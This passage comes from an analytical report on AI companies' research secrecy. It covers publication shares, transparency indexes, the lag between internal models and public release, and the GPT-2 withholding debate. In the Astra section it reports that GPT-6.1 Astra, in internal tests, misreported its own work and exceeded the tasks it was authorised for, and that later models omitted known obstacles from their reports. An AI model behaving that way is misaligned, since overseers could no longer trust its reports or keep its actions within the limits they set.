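| Mixed, after reassigning the unknown papers | 3,332 (27%) | 12,380 (28%) |

Before correction, the number of mixed papers nearly tripled while their share fell from 20% to 17%, the same pattern as Fernhill's. But the model couldn't classify about a third of the papers in 2021 and a somewhat larger share in 2025, so Maganur and Kejriwal inspected 50 of these from each year by hand and divided the rest in the same proportions. After this correction, the mixed share no longer falls.

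The correction is uncertain because it adds nearly 5,000 mixed papers for 2025 based on only 15 found among 50 inspected. With a sample that small, the true mixed share could easily be five percentage points higher or lower. The uncorrected figure is also unreliable, because the December 2025 data were incomplete and contained only 12 mixed papers among more than 3,000. The safest reading is that company researchers neither withdrew from arXiv nor came to dominate it.

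Their results also give little sign that vision and language research are unusually open to industry. Mixed papers made up 23% of the preprints in language, 21% in vision and 20% in machine learning. These percentages pool all five years and describe who wrote the papers, not how much they disclosed.

### How often companies and universities write together

Maganur and Kejriwal also argue that companies and universities collaborate far less than they could. A raw count of mixed papers would be misleading, because a bigger team is more likely to include somebody from each side by accident. They correct for this with an index:

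collaboration index = actual share of mixed papers ÷ share expected if authors teamed up at random

If a fraction *a* of all authors are academics and the rest work in industry, the chance that a random team of *k* people includes both kinds is:

1 − *a*ᵏ − (1 − *a*)ᵏ

For example, if three-quarters of authors are academics, a random team of five would be mixed 76% of the time. If only 20% of five-author papers are mixed, the index is 0.20 ÷ 0.76, or about 0.26. The real monthly values mostly lay between 0.23 and 0.37, or between 0.33 and 0.47 after correcting for unknown papers. They showed no lasting rise or fall.

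Maganur and Kejriwal interpret the low values as a sign of an institutional divide, which they attribute partly to the cost of computing power. The random baseline may exaggerate this divide. Researchers mostly write papers with people who work near them, so an index for two neighbouring universities would probably also be well below one. Without a comparison to such a pair, or to another science, we can't infer much about secrecy from the level of the index. Its stability is more informative, because the index should have fallen if many companies had begun forbidding joint work with academics.

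### What industry's papers share

A company can also open or close its research by changing what it puts in each paper. Coakley and colleagues checked the experimental papers in their sample for seven things that help other people repeat an experiment:

- a link to the code
- data that anyone can obtain
- how the authors divided the data for training and testing
- an outline of the algorithm
- the hardware
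- the versions of the software
- the settings of the experiment

Among papers in general, the share with open code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024, and the share with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%. The conferences deserve little of the credit. NeurIPS introduced a checklist for reproducible research in 2019 and other conferences followed, but improvement sped up afterwards in only 15 of 35 combinations of conference and checklist item.

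Coakley and colleagues compared industry with academia on each item, at each conference, in each year. Academic papers did better more often until 2017, and papers with an industry author have done better more often since 2018. Over the whole period, industry did better in 200 comparisons and academia in 177, a difference that could be due to chance.

The tally counts naming the hardware as much as releasing the code, which matters because industry and academic papers do well on different items. From 2022 to 2024, industry papers were nearly always ahead on using open data and describing how they split it, while academic papers stayed ahead on releasing code at almost every conference. The gap in code may be small, since it was only about one percentage point in the earliest papers (10.9% against 9.9%), but code is what a competitor would most like to have.

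Coakley and colleagues themselves raise a less flattering explanation for industry's improvement. Companies may have stopped publishing the work closest to their products, leaving mostly papers by researchers who follow academic habits. Fernhill could produce this effect. In 2021 it releases code with 15 of its 20 papers, all except the five about its main model. In 2025 it publishes nothing about the main model and releases code with all 30 of its papers. Its code-sharing rate rises from 75% to 100%, even though outsiders know less about the work that matters most.

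The measurements are also fairly crude. The language model checked whether a paper's text mentioned a link to code, but not whether the code was complete or still online. Coakley and colleagues also estimate that the share of experimental papers whose results others could reproduce rose from 28% to 64%. That estimate depends on an earlier replication study in which researchers reproduced six of seven papers that shared code and data, and five of 15 that shared only data. An increase is believable, but samples of seven and 15 papers are too small to support a precise figure for a whole field.

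### Fewer papers, many citations

Industry's papers have remained influential despite its smaller share. Gnewuch and Ruas found that papers from 2018 to 2022 had a median of 86 citations if a company had provided funding, 44 if only public or non-profit bodies had, and 10 if they listed no funder. By 2022, AI researchers were citing company-funded papers more often than expected from the number of such papers.

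Gnewuch and Ruas's most striking claim, that 12% of company-funded papers had high citation impact against 4% and 2% for the others, is much weaker than the medians. The 12% is the group's h5-index divided by its number of papers. An h5-index of 570 means that 570 papers from a five-year period have at least 570 citations each. The publicly funded group had an index of 893, so its papers needed at least 893 citations to count, and its index was then divided by more than five times as many papers. An h5-index grows more slowly than the number of papers behind it, so this calculation tends to give smaller groups higher percentages.

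Type of funding also explains little of the difference in citations between individual papers. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 between the two and say that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation, but the share of variation explained is the square of the correlation, which is under 2%.

Industry's medians may be high partly because of the kind of work companies choose to release. Gnewuch and Ruas give the example of PyTorch, Meta's software library for machine learning, which researchers cite whenever they build on it. A company has good reason to publish such tools and explain them well, as it does with a common standard. Heavy citation shows that other people found the published work useful, but not whether it included the company's best work.

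### What companies disclose about their main models

All these counts give a paper on a side project the same weight as one on a company's leading product. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, the source of the 2025 transparency scores discussed earlier, covers only the leading product and the company's practices around it. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have compiled it since 2023. In the 2025 edition, 34 of the 100 one-point indicators concerned what went into the model, and for some of these a company had to name its five main sources of a given type of training data.

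| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Where the information came from | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Original | Researchers' own searches | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | Original | Reports from the companies | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | Revised | Reports from 7 companies, searches for 6 | 41 | 95 |

In their 2024 reports, companies revealed something new on an average of 16.6 indicators each, according to Wan and colleagues. Several disclosed for the first time how much computing power and what hardware they had used for training. Much of what companies left out in 2023 was therefore missing because nobody had asked for it in a form that made answering worthwhile, not because they considered it vital to protect.

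Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report in 2025, down from 74% in 2024. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that companies score considerably higher when they take part, so some of the later fall in scores reflects lost interest in the index rather than a new policy of secrecy.

The addition of four companies in 2025 also accounts for about half of the apparent fall in the average score, before any adjustment for the revised indicators. DeepSeek scored 32 points, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Without them, the average would have been 49 instead of 41.

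Some companies' scores fell too far to be explained this way. Meta dropped from 60 to 31, and Mistral, a French developer, from 55 to 18. Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* notes that Meta never published a technical report for Llama 4, its main model that year, and that British lawmakers criticized Google for publishing its Gemini 2.5 report late. IBM and Writer raised their scores. IBM was the only company to describe its training data in enough detail for outside researchers to replicate it.

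Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) gave Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI no points for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. It assessed OpenAI on o3, a later reasoning model in the same line as o1. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the questions used to test its model, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of a high benchmark score is due to answers in the training data.

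The total score doesn't distinguish between kinds of disclosure. A company gets the same credit for a clear policy on what users may do as for revealing its computing power, so it could improve its score without revealing any more about its training method. The index is also becoming outdated in a fast-changing field. In October 2026, Exame still reported the third edition, from December 2025, as the current one, and that edition doesn't cover any model released in 2026.

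### Research that leaves no record

The studies support two modest conclusions. First, industry's share of papers at leading AI conferences has shrunk since about 2020, although its number of papers may well have grown and its share of arXiv preprints shows no clear change. Second, several of the best-known companies now disclose less about their flagship models than they did in 2024. This drop in disclosure is better evidence of secrecy, because it concerns the work a company has most reason to protect.

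Neither measures how much research companies never publish. Companies' share of conference papers could shrink because they were blocking papers, but also because universities were growing faster or company researchers were writing blog posts instead. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing how many results a company's researchers obtained. The records of an internal publication review, like the one at Google DeepMind, would help, since they would contain the papers that managers delayed or refused. They would still miss results that researchers never wrote up because they expected a refusal.

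The conference would have published the same 30 papers from Fernhill whether the company withheld ten publishable results or 270. Its researchers would have obtained 40 such results in 2025 in the first case and 300 in the second.

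## Models that companies use but have not released

Companies find it harder to hide a model than a result nobody wrote up, because they usually want to use, test and eventually sell the model, and each step involves more people. Outsiders can therefore date at least part of the period between training and release for several well-known models.

### From training to release

After pre-training a model, a company refines it, tests it, lets its own staff use it, gives some outsiders access and then releases it. These steps overlap and the model keeps changing, so it may be useful well before it is finished.

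In February 2026, OpenAI researchers gave First Proof, a set of ten research-level mathematics problems, to a model that was still in training. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the model soon solved two of the problems, and at least three more as training continued. OpenAI at first thought a sixth proof was right, but changed its mind after mathematicians examined it. The researchers helped a little by suggesting which strategies to retry and, for some problems, choosing the best of several attempts.

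Outside testers usually get a model late in the process. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, received its first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before the release. The UK's AI Security Institute had 11 days before release to test Claude Opus 4.5 and seven to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. These dates come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* by miclchen, who compiled them with an AI model's help and spot-checked them. Each date shows only that the model existed by then, and many developers never disclose when outside testing began.

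Stix and colleagues point out that during internal deployment, staff may run a model with fewer safeguards than customers get, or let it change the company's code and training systems. Companies have begun to acknowledge internal deployment, but only briefly. In the contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the section on internal deployment and the one after it both start on page 7, so the section is less than a page long.

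Even a general release can reach some places later than others. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the research organisation GovAI, covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the US or not at all. While Claude 3 Opus was the highest-ranked model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, people in the EU waited 71 days to use it through Anthropic's website, although developers there could already build it into their own software.

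### Delay or retention?

A company that spends another month fixing a safety problem is delaying a release. If it could release the model safely but prefers to keep the advantage for itself, it is retaining the model. Outsiders can't easily tell the difference at the time, because a company that wants to retain a model can always say it needs more testing. The best clue comes once the stated reason no longer applies, when a company that was only delaying should release the model or a better successor.

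Companies also keep some models private for reasons unrelated to how advanced they are. Google's engineers use an internal coding assistant, "Gemini for Google", trained on the company's private data, according to Acharya and Delaney's AI Frontiers essay. They also mention that in July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal language models. It is very unlikely that all 52 were better than xAI's public models. Most were probably variants, experiments or older versions, so the number of unreleased models a company has is a poor measure of how far ahead it is.

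### GPT-4 and the 2025 mathematics model

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. In between, it launched ChatGPT with an older model, so millions of people got their first impression of the technology from a model that OpenAI had already surpassed. Some of them then used GPT-4 without knowing it, because the Bing chatbot that Microsoft launched on 7 February 2023 ran on an early version, which Microsoft didn't confirm until GPT-4's release. The delay of about seven months was ordinary, since OpenAI spent much of it on safety work and then sold the model. OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, after better models had replaced it.

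On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 points out of 42. Outsiders could read its proofs but couldn't use the model, and learned little about how it worked. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems*, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown attributes the result to "new experimental general-purpose techniques" but gives no technical details. Engadget's *OpenAI's experimental model achieved gold at the International Math Olympiad* reports that the company didn't expect to release anything as good at mathematics for several months.

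OpenAI does not appear to have released that model. But on 27 November 2025, 131 days after OpenAI announced its result, DeepSeek released the weights of DeepSeekMath-V2 and claimed gold-medal performance on the same Olympiad problems. This gave the public a rough match for the OpenAI model's best-known ability, though DeepSeek had specialised its model in mathematics and OpenAI described its own as general-purpose.

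### Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind Project Glasswing, in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations. The public knew roughly what the model could do but couldn't try it. People outside the programme learned more from later results, such as Anthropic's report in late July that it had used the model to find weaknesses in cryptography. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, noted that Anthropic had spent $100,000 on the work.

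Anthropic soon made a related model, Claude Fable, widely available, but according to GovAI's study, US export controls led the company to withdraw both Fable and Mythos. The current versions came out on 9 November. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2 but has fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and organisations must pass verification to use it. Anthropic apparently never released the Preview to the general public, but it now restricts access to some of a model's abilities instead of the whole model.

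### Three versions of Astra

OpenAI revealed GPT-6 Astra about a month before releasing it. By 1 August 2026, OpenAI had published solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. It said nobody had made progress on the main result for any of them in at least a decade. It credited "an internal version of Astra, our next major model" and said each solution had cost less than $2,000. Willison pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

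OpenAI then ran more tests and concluded that Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that this put the model at the "Critical" level in the company's risk framework, so it needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*), after what looks like an ordinary safety delay.

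OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September it said it had shelved the model. In internal tests, the model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, sometimes misreporting what it had done, and had gone beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said it "didn't quite meet the bar" and added that the bar was particularly high for models the company releases to users. Her comments don't establish whether OpenAI's own staff kept using the model.

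OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra. By 10 November, its release page listed two smaller models from the 6.1 series but not Astra, and a week later the company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable systems after a pause. The new model still had some of the same problems. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that both 6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, so OpenAI evidently released the new model before eliminating that kind of behaviour.

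A wish to stay ahead of competitors is a poor explanation for why OpenAI held this model back, because the company gave a specific reason, put up with bad publicity and released a successor 50 days later. But outsiders have only OpenAI's account of the failed tests.

### The model behind 722 manuscripts

In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that another internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Later that month the company said a model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems in less than a month of training, but didn't say which ones. Some mathematicians complained they could not check this claim, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

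On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, which it grouped into 372 families of related results. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) links them to the same unnamed model as the Navier–Stokes claim. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The success rate would be about 9% if each family answered exactly one problem, which may not be the case. Because OpenAI gave the number of problems attempted, this announcement was more informative than the August one about Astra, which gave only the successes.

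An advisory group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton had urged AI companies to publish results promptly and disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind them. OpenAI consulted the group but followed only some of its advice. It said that each result took, on average, computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time, and it published abridged summaries of the reasoning for ten families. It didn't name the model or publish the prompts.

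OpenAI wrote many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step, though somebody still has to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript. The other proofs need ordinary refereeing, which can take years for a major result. OpenAI warned that some might contain errors, and *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the advisers as calling the publication "the beginning, not the completion".

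Even correct proofs are weak evidence of an unreleased model's general ability, because outsiders can't give it new problems, see how often it fails or test it on other work. They can do all of this with Meta's Muse Spark, which helped mathematicians solve five open problems through its ordinary chat window.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI said it was working to release the model responsibly but gave no date. None of the releases OpenAI listed up to 10 November appears to be this model, and the company introduced GPT-6.2 Astra a week later as a model for difficult professional projects. OpenAI describes a delay, but without a release date, outsiders can't yet rule out that it will keep the model to itself. OpenAI isn't the only company to announce results from an unreleased model. Axios' *AI is changing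 math* (2026) mentions work by an unreleased research version of Claude.

### Why keep the best model in-house?

Stix and colleagues argue that AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable workers an AI company has, so a company may gain more from using a model that can do their job internally than from selling access to it. The leading company could use the model to build a better one sooner, use that one to build the next, and extend its lead each time. If it sold access, its rivals could do the same. Stix and colleagues therefore expect companies to release fewer of their best systems and to use some only internally, perhaps for as long as they are in service.

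Whether a company should sell access to a model or keep it in-house depends heavily on how much the model speeds up its research. Suppose that Fernhill, the invented company from earlier sections, has a model that makes its researchers 20% more productive. In six months they would make 7.2 months' worth of progress. If each month of lead is worth $10 million, the extra 1.2 months are worth $12 million. But if Fernhill could sell access for $5 million a month, keeping the model in-house would cost it $30 million in lost sales, so it should sell. If the model doubled its researchers' output, Fernhill would gain six months, worth $60 million, and should keep the model. With these numbers, keeping the model is the better choice once the speed-up passes 50%.

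The example assumes that progress speeds up in proportion to researchers' work, but researchers may spend much of their time waiting for experiments to run. If computing power matters as much at the frontier as Mertens and colleagues found, a model would have to speed up research work by considerably more than 50% to justify keeping it unreleased.

Competition also pushes companies to release models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all launched flagship models between 9 and 18 November 2026, and Anthropic priced Fable 5.2 a fifth below the previous version. At the time, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic was days away from listing its shares. Investors at those prices expect sales to grow rapidly, and customers may leave if they can get a better model elsewhere. GovAI's study found that delayed and withheld releases in Europe generally became less common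 over time, and suggested this may be partly because the companies had become more commercial.

GPT-6.2 Astra is the best test of the retention argument so far. OpenAI rated it "High" for AI self-improvement, meaning that it could contribute substantially to AI research. According to the retention argument, a company should keep such a model to itself, but OpenAI put it on sale even though rivals could use it in their own research. OpenAI described Astra as the first model at this level that it was deploying externally, so it may have had an earlier one in-house.

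### Are internal models six months ahead?

People who follow AI often guess that companies' internal models are about six months ahead of what the public can use. The seven-month wait before GPT-4's release probably helped to establish that figure, and some employees' remarks also seem to support it. When OpenAI announced its Olympiad result, Brown wrote in a post that Simon Willison reproduced that people at leading laboratories usually know where the frontier is "months before anyone else". But Brown added that this result was brand new and had surprised many researchers at OpenAI itself, so the public learned of it almost as soon as they did.

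The dated cases give the following gaps. For GPT-5.5, the first date is the day a biosecurity organisation, SecureBio, began testing it.

| Model | First dated sign | First public match | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | The same model, March 2023 | About 7 months |
| GPT-5 | 10 July 2025 | The same model, 7 August 2025 | 4 weeks |
| OpenAI's 2025 mathematics model | 19 July 2025 | DeepSeekMath-V2, 27 November 2025 (mathematics only) | About 4 months |
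| GPT-5.5 | 2 April 2026 | The same model, 23 April 2026 | 3 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | By 1 August 2026 | The same model, 3 September 2026 | About 5 weeks |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November 2026 | About 7 weeks |
| Model behind the manuscripts | September 2026 | None known by mid-November 2026 | At least 6 weeks |

Only GPT-4's gap reaches six months. The other gaps could be much longer than measured, because each model existed before the first dated evidence of it. If two of the months of internal use that Acharya and Delaney describe came before METR received GPT-5, the real gap was about three months. Six months is possible for some models but looks high as a typical figure.

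OpenAI's release schedule is another reason for doubt. It released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days apart. At that pace, if its internal models were always six months ahead, it would already have had at least two successors to GPT-6.2 Astra when it released that model. That would be surprising for a company that had just paused training, but less so if the versions differ mainly in post-training, because the underlying model could then be much older than its release date suggests.

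A company's unreleased model can also be months ahead of its own products but only about as capable as its rivals' products. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were "neck and neck", according to thezvi. Fable came out eight days before Astra, so during those days the public already had access to a model about as capable, by that measure, as the one OpenAI had not yet released.

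An unreleased model is not necessarily better at everything. A model that thinks for hours about a proof may be too slow and expensive for writing emails or fixing small bugs. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, many of the company's employees use GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper of the two public models, by default. That would be odd if they had a model that was six months ahead at everyday work.

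The top score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a hidden model six months ahead would score about seven points higher than the best public one, slightly less than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A lead of five to seven weeks would add one to two points. Both estimates assume that hidden models follow the public trend. The model behind the manuscripts may be much further ahead in mathematics but ordinary in other areas, and a single score would not show this.

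Nobody regularly publishes a measurement of the gap, because companies seldom disclose when staff first used a model or how that early version scored on tests. The public cases are also a biased sample. A company is more likely to announce an unreleased model that has solved a famous problem than one that is slightly better at working with spreadsheets, which makes hidden models look more impressive than they typically are. But a company that had a large lead and wanted to protect it would say nothing, so its model would be missing from the table.

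## Withholding research to prevent harm

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model itself behaved. Developers also withhold work because of what other people might do with it. The argument for this kind of secrecy has four premises:

- Some AI results would help people do harm.
- Publishing those results brings them to such people sooner, or to more of them.
- Withholding a result delays misuse more than it delays defence.
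- The developer can tell in advance which results are dangerous.

If all four are true, withholding the dangerous results makes people safer. But publication also speeds up useful science and lets outsiders see what a company is working on, and those benefits could be worth some extra risk.

The premise that some results help people do harm is easy to accept. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) mentions criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. The other premises hold for some kinds of result but not others.

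### Who gains from publication

A publication helps an attacker only if they can use the knowledge and could not have got it another way. The attackers who gain most are therefore skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone".

Different parts of a publication help different people. An original idea is most useful to capable groups that had nearly found it themselves. Code helps less skilled people, because an expert could rewrite it from the paper. Weights help anyone who can't afford to train the model. Suppose Fernhill, the invented company from earlier sections, discovers that its proof-solving model is also good at breaking into banks' computers. Publishing the method would mainly help rival companies and some governments, but publishing the weights would also help ordinary criminals.

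Researchers often say that withholding is pointless because somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should disregard this and ask what they would want the whole field to do, since otherwise everyone could use the same excuse. That is a sensible way to choose a norm, but it doesn't make the norm effective, because attackers can read a result even if only one group in 50 publishes it.

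### Why software flaws are a special case

When Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper, AI researchers were borrowing arguments from computer security, where publication often helps defenders. A software company can often fix a flaw completely within weeks and deliver the fix to users through automatic updates. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so secrecy offers limited protection. These facts support coordinated disclosure.

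Other weaknesses are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, because the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing the locks in each building by hand. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, because the design of a uranium centrifuge helps a country make a bomb but doesn't help its neighbours defend themselves against one.

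Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. The telephone fraud worked because people treat a familiar voice as proof of identity, and no software update can change that. Software might detect fake voices, but it would have to monitor everyone's calls and would sometimes flag real people. Attackers could also run their fakes through the detector and use only those that passed. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would make people less safe in a significant fraction of AI cases. They compared fields rather than counting cases, so their analysis doesn't establish how large that fraction is.

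A simple example shows how much depends on the speed of the defence. Suppose that attackers need one month to use a result after Fernhill publishes it, or eight months to discover it themselves. Defenders start work as soon as they learn of the weakness. If Fernhill tells nobody, they learn of it from the first attack. People would then be vulnerable for the following periods:

| What Fernhill does | Software that takes 3 months to fix | Habits that take 60 months to change |
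|---|---|---|
| Publishes the result | 2 months | 59 months |
| Tells nobody | 3 months | 60 months |
| Tells only the defenders | None | 52 months |

Complete silence postpones the first attack by seven months but leaves people vulnerable for slightly longer once attacks begin. Telling only the defenders works best in both columns, provided that none of them leaks the result. It achieves much less when the weakness is a habit, because eight months' notice is a small part of the five years the defence takes. When defences are slow, the case for publishing is weaker, but a few months of secrecy can't solve the problem either.

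### The GPT-2 release

In 2019 OpenAI withheld most of a language model, GPT-2, saying people might misuse it. Shevlane reconstructed the episode in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a study that drew on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community. GPT-2 was much better than earlier models at continuing a short prompt with several fairly coherent paragraphs. When OpenAI gave it two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it added a fictional biologist from the University of La Paz who had found them by chance.

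On 14 February 2019, OpenAI published a paper about GPT-2 and released the smallest of the model's four versions. It withheld the three larger versions, the training data and the training code because it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text. A senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that people had urged the company not to release the model before the US elections in November 2018. OpenAI's staff also wanted to set a precedent before the stakes became higher. Jack Clark, then its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one.

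Many researchers criticized OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. Some thought the company was exaggerating the danger to get attention, since the model was only slightly better than earlier ones on a standard test of word prediction. Some complained that journalists had tried the model before scientists could. Others thought withholding it was futile because a competent person with enough computing power could copy it within a month or two.

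Rowan Zellers, a researcher at the University of Washington, made the more serious objection that keeping the model from researchers was itself the greatest danger, because they would have no defence ready when somebody less scrupulous built one. OpenAI later gave outside groups access to the larger versions under strict conditions, but six months after the release it had named only four. In late May Zellers and his colleagues published Grover, a similar model designed to write fake news. They also published programs that detected its output, and Zellers gave the largest version to researchers who emailed him.

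In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had reproduced the largest version of GPT-2 and planned to release it. Google had given him the computing power, which he valued at about $43,000. OpenAI staff explained the risks but didn't fully persuade him. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the safety of very advanced AI, then told him that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but that it was important to have a norm that let developers take their time with more dangerous models later. Leahy agreed and kept his model private. It turned out to be considerably worse than OpenAI's.

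Two graduate students at Brown University released a full-size copy in August. They used $500,000 worth of free computing power, again from Google, but one of them thought a patient person could do it for under $10,000. The software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model in September. Google's cloud-computing business supported all of these projects, and the same student believed it wanted to advertise its chips. Google had no stake in the models themselves, but its support made OpenAI's restriction much easier to get around.

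OpenAI meanwhile released larger versions of GPT-2 in May, August and November, according to *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* explained that misuse of the August version could still change its plan to release the full model. No evidence of such misuse appeared, and the November release was the full model.

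Shevlane calls the policy a partial success and estimates that it delayed public access to a comparable model by about four to seven months. Several companies cooperated. Hugging Face promised not to release a larger model before OpenAI did, and the Israeli company AI21 did the same even though it thought OpenAI was overestimating the risk. Nvidia withheld the weights of an even larger model but published the training code, which helped only people who could pay for the chips to train it.

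The delay probably didn't prevent much harm. OpenAI reported in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". By then the smallest version had been public for almost nine months and the Brown students' copy for more than two, so a serious danger would probably have produced some evidence. But machine-written text can be hard to recognise, and OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't be aware of every threat.

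The episode also casts doubt on developers' ability to predict which results are dangerous. OpenAI had a similar difficulty in 2021 with its staged release of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Its staff worried about surveillance, but a member of the policy team told Shevlane that they had paid less attention to the possibility of using CLIP to guide image generators, which became a popular use.

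### From staged release to vetted users

OpenAI changed its approach with GPT-3 in 2020, when it kept the weights private and sold access through an interface. Training GPT-3 took at least ten times as much computing power as training GPT-2, so students could no longer reproduce the model with a cloud company's spare chips. The interface also let OpenAI see how customers used the model and cut off those who abused it, which a developer cannot do once it publishes the weights.

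Developers have since tried to restrict particular abilities instead of whole models. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 to the public with extra filters for questions about biological and other weapons, because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with only basic technical training. By November 2026 Anthropic was selling one underlying model in two versions, the public Fable 5.2 and the restricted Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI was limiting its cybersecurity model to vetted users.

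These companies often describe the abilities they restrict. For example, when OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability, it warned defenders without giving anyone a working attack. A criminal who can't train a leading model learns little from such an announcement, but a government or rival company learns that a large investment could produce the same ability. The warning still seems worth giving, since the groups able to act on that information were probably pursuing the same ability already.

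Restricting access still gives defenders only a limited amount of time. Epoch AI's estimates put open-weight models four to ten months behind the best models in general ability, but the gap in hacking or biology may be different. If it is similar, defenders have that long before anyone can download a comparable model and remove its safeguards. They can fix a good deal of software in that time, but they can't do much about people's trust in a familiar voice.

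### Telling safety from commercial secrecy

Leahy first assumed that OpenAI was withholding GPT-2 out of corporate greed. Critics of closed models still suspect similar motives. CSET quotes the complaint that some large companies don't want to compete with free models, so their lobbyists portray AI as so dangerous that governments should license big models. In 2023, OpenAI made this suspicion more plausible by citing both competition and safety as reasons for omitting basic facts from its GPT-4 report.

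Defenders of withholding can reply that a company may profit from a restriction and still be right about the danger. Commercial motives also don't explain the withholding of GPT-2 well, because OpenAI was then a non-profit with no product based on the model. But OpenAI gained publicity, and a month later it created an arm that could take investors' money.

Outsiders can't observe a company's motives directly, but they can compare its actions with what each motive would lead it to do. A company that fears misuse has good reason to share the result privately with people who can prepare a defence and with independent evaluators who can check whether the danger is real, whereas a company protecting a trade secret has reason to tell as few outsiders as possible.

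Fear of misuse should also lead a company to withhold only the dangerous part of its research. Fernhill, for example, might block its model from helping with break-ins but still publish the model's size and the sources of its training data. A company trying to stay ahead of competitors would withhold whatever helps them, even if it isn't dangerous.

OpenAI partly passes both tests for GPT-2, because it published a paper explaining how it had built the model and let a few outside groups study the larger versions. For GPT-4, it passes the first test because it recruited outside experts to look for dangers. It does badly on the second because it did not disclose which hardware trained the model, although that information would be of little use to a fraudster. Anthropic does better with Claude Mythos Preview, because it gave the model to organisations that defend software and later sold the same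 underlying model in two forms. It still had a commercial reason to do both, since the defenders may become customers and the safer version brings in money.

A company can also fail the tests for innocent reasons. It may be unable to separate the dangerous part of a result from the rest, or may fear that evaluators will leak it. A company that cares mostly about appearances can give evaluators a model a week before release, too late for them to change much. The tests are most useful when a company fails both without explaining why.

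### Openness and the race to build advanced AI

A developer might also withhold research because publishing it would leave everyone less time to make AI safe. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks nearly any increase in openness is desirable in the short run, since more people can use existing methods at little extra cost. He is more worried about the long run, when developers may be competing to build AI that far exceeds human abilities.

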